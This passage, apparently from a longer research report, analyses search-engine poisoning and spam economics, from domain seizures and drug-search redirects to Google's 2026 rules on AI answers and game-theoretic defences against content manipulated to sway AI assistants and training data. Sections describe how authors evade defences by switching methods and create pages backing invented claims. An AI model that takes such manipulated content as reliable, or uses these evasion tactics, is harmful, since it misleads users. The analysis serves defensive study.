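On these averages, a shop that returned after a seizure lost about a tenth of its selling time in cases brought by the first firm and about a fifth in cases brought by the second. Some shops lost none, such as a fake Chanel shop that had already moved to a second domain when the brand's lawyers seized its first in July 2014. The shop received 93,509 visits that July and August and, by the researchers' estimate, about one order for every 151 visits, or roughly 620 orders.

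Domain seizures did little damage because domains were the cheapest part of the business. A new one cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The doorways, which held the search rankings, stayed online, so a campaign only had to point them at a new domain, as one did within 24 hours. Wang and colleagues recommend identifying a campaign's whole network and acting against all of it.

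Earlier work by Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) suggests that some spammers faced very little pressure. For *Juice*, they infiltrated a network of hacked sites that promoted scams such as fake antivirus software. The network was fairly small and its membership changed slowly, whereas email spam networks tend to be larger and replace their machines often.

### Four years of drug searches

In *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014), Leontiadis, Moore and Christin followed a similar trade from April 2010 to September 2013. They collected Google's results for 218 searches about medicines, including harmless ones such as a drug's side effects. Between November 2010 and the end of the study, hacked sites that redirected visitors made up 38.8% of the results, unlicensed pharmacies 16.9%, and licensed pharmacies 0.2%.

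The researchers compared the share of redirecting results before and after several changes that could have affected the attackers.

| Change | Share of results that redirected visitors |
|---|---|
| Google's Panda update, February 2011 | Fell by 2.3 percentage points, but by June was 15.5 points higher than in April |
| Google gradually stops telling sites what a visitor searched for, October 2011 to March 2012 | Rose by 9.9 points |
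| Major browsers switch to encrypted search, July 2012 to January 2013 | Levelled off, then fell |

The last two changes matter because a hacked site often redirected only people who had searched for drugs, so that its owner would not notice. Without the search terms, the site could not identify those visitors. Google announced its change well in advance to help honest sites prepare, which also gave the attackers time to find other methods. The browser changes may have had more effect, but the researchers did not establish that these changes caused the fall. As redirects declined in 2013, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common, so part of the trade had probably just changed tactics.

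Hacked sites were also cleaned up faster. The median time before one stopped redirecting visitors or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. Attackers compensated by hacking more sites, and the number of infected sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four at its peak. Four times as many infections, each lasting half as long, would double the number active at any moment, which fits the rise in redirecting results from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012.

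Leontiadis and colleagues found that the servers that sent visitors from hacked sites to pharmacies were a better target. These servers lasted a median of 86 days, compared with 34 for the hacked sites and 59 for the pharmacies. They were also concentrated, with only seven hosting networks supporting more than ten of them a day. When one American host apparently shut them out in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network, so the researchers recommend that hosts act together and that search engines demote the hacked sites at the same time. The study did not measure the pharmacies' income, so it cannot show which countermeasures cost them money.

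### Cutting off card payments

A spammer can replace a domain in minutes, but replacing a bank account that accepts card payments takes longer. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled the payments for 95% of the products advertised in spam email. The estimate is based on a few dozen test purchases, weighted by how much email advertised each seller. Few banks accept these sellers as customers. According to Savage, opening an account could require a visit in person, background checks and money up front, and a seller who lost an account could also lose money the bank had held back.

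Krebs on Security (2012) described how brand owners put pressure on shops through their banks. Researchers identified each shop's bank by making test purchases. The brand owners then complained to Visa, whose contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. Visa warned the bank, which could be fined if it did not comply.

The researchers followed what happened after a seller stopped using an account. When a brand owner had complained about the account, the seller's next successful payment went through the same bank in about 10% of cases, compared with 36% when nobody had complained. But later purchases failed in 21% of cases after a complaint, not much more than the 18% without one. The complaints therefore mostly forced sellers to change banks, which took time and sometimes cost them a large deposit. Sellers of pirated software were hurt most, and several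 closed, because one manufacturer complained about each new account.

Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks alone would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. The payment companies behind the shops adapted. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* explained that they built systems to reject investigators' purchases while accepting those of real customers. These systems combined ordinary fraud checks with blacklists shared among the companies.

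This approach works only when the product is illegal. Nearly all the promotional articles that Tang and colleagues found for lesser-known clients in China advertised ordinary goods and services. A card network would have no obvious reason to close a cosmetics company's account because its agency had planted articles for AI assistants to find.

### Google's 2026 rules on AI answers

In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers, which gave it a basis for penalising a page that manipulates those answers even if the page does not rank unusually well. But Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

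In October, Google revised its advice on spam in user-generated content to cover tools that let people publish AI output or small web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). If users only need to share a page by link, Google recommends blocking crawlers or adding a noindex tag, which asks search engines to leave the page out of their results. It also tells platforms to watch for sudden jumps in the number of public pages and for a few users who create a large share of them. A noindex tag is weaker protection for training data, because a crawler has to download the page before it can read the tag.

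Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that on 1 October Google updated its guidance on how AI-written content can comply with its policies. Site owners must now check such content for accuracy by hand before publishing it. Lily Ray, a search consultant, took this change and the four spam updates Google had released in 2026 as signs that a large ranking update was coming.

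Ray's analysis covers listicles in which a company ranks its own product first. According to the article's title, AI Overviews cited these pages 38% less. In a test with 100 searches for business software, 83% of the AI answers that cited such a page did not recommend the company that had ranked itself first. The page had apparently supplied information for answers that recommended the company's competitors.

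Neither figure shows that Google's enforcement worked. AI Overviews might cite fewer of these pages because Google demoted them, because Google changed how it chooses sources in general, or because companies rewrote or deleted them. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare pages that rank their owner first with similar pages that don't, before and after a known update.

The 83% figure has no baseline either. If Google would have recommended those companies in only 5% of answers without their listicles, appearing in 17% would be a gain. The model may also discount a company's praise of itself even if Google applies no spam penalty. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest, since consultancies like hers help companies recover from Google's penalties.

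### When competition for attention settles

Even legal businesses that would prefer not to manipulate rankings may do so because their competitors do. Game theory can help explain when such a contest stabilizes. Suppose two shops compete for customers worth $100 a day, and each decides how much to spend promoting its page.

If the higher spender gets every customer, the two shops' spending never settles. Each can outspend the other by a dollar until the cost approaches $100. One shop then does better to give up, so the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, and the cycle starts again.

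If the customers instead divide in proportion to spending, a shop that spends x while its rival spends y makes a profit of

100 × x/(x + y) − x

The contest settles when each shop spends $25 a day. Each then gets half of the customers and makes a daily profit of $25, and a shop that raised its spending to $35 would make only about $23. This is wasteful because the shops together spend $50 a day and still split the customers equally. If penalties halved the value of the customers that promotion could win, each shop would spend $12.50.

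Ordinary search is closer to the winner-takes-all contest because most people click one of the top few results. An AI answer that recommends several brands may be closer to the shared one.

Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and other researchers have studied contests in which authors change their documents to rank higher. Xu and colleagues analyse a version for AI answers in which each page has some probability of a citation. The probability rises with the page's quality and falls with the penalty for manipulation. In each round, an author sees the platform's latest defence and rewrites a page. The platform sees the page before and after the change but has to infer the author's method. The benefit of updating the defence is proportional to

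accuracy of the inference × amount of manipulation × strength of the penalty

so an author can weaken the defence by switching to a method that the platform has not recognised.

The contest can settle into a bad state in which the penalty is weak, because manipulation is hard to tell from quality, and authors have already made every real improvement worth the effort. Further rounds then change little. This result covers only small changes around that state, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that every contest ends there.

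Their remedy gives a page credit when a rewrite makes facts from the original easier to find. It assumes that such facts are unrelated to manipulation, and the correlation between the two in their data was close to zero. The table shows the results for shopping questions.

| Defence | Share of the rewritten page's visibility that the defence removed | Page's final visibility, compared with no rewriting |
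|---|---|---|
| Warning to the model | 2.7% | −2.0% |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% |
| Removing typical GEO phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty plus credit for facts | 14.4% | +2.2% |

Removing suspicious pages cost their owners half of their normal visibility, whereas the new method left it almost unchanged. But the combined score that Xu and colleagues use to rank the defences, which adds the two columns, has an odd property. If n is the page's visibility without rewriting, r its visibility after rewriting and d its visibility once the defence acts, the score is

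(1 − d/r) + (d/n − 1) = d/n − d/r

This is positive only when r is greater than n, so rewriting must be beneficial before the defence acts. A defence that made rewriting pointless from the start would score zero. The new method also scored higher on separate quality ratings, but by a smaller margin. Its rewritten pages averaged 0.760 out of 1, compared with 0.741 for the next best method, and its answers averaged 0.520, compared with 0.515.

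The method worked less well when the researchers told authors the rule, but it still helped far more than a simple warning because the easiest way to earn credit was to present real facts. However, the method needs an earlier version of the page, so a new page cannot earn credit. When the researchers tried checking claims against outside pages instead, an author could create a page to support an invented claim, and many such claims escaped detection.

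### Penalties, appeals and corrections in AI systems

Google can deter spam because a penalized site loses visitors. A developer who drops a page from a training corpus protects the model but does not deter the author, who loses nothing. The author also gets no notice, so an attacker may not know that the text must change to get past the filter, unless the filter is public.

Companies that run AI search engines are in a stronger position. A page that Google removes from its ordinary results cannot appear in its AI answers either. A company whose assistant has its own index could warn site owners in a similar way. The warning would matter only to owners who value the assistant's recommendations, but more owners will value them as people use assistants to choose products.

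Appeals also matter more for retrieval than for training. An honest author loses little if a training filter wrongly drops an article, but a restaurant that an assistant wrongly treats as spam may lose customers. To appeal, the owner would first have to discover the mistake, which is difficult when answers vary between users and from day to day. Google avoids this problem with manual actions by emailing the site owner.

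Corrections are slowest after training, because a false claim that a model has learned may last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. This favors the poisoner when profit is weighed against replacement cost, since a single payment can buy a long period of use that seizing a domain can't shorten. That comparison also matters little to a government that plants propaganda, because it does not need the pages to make money.
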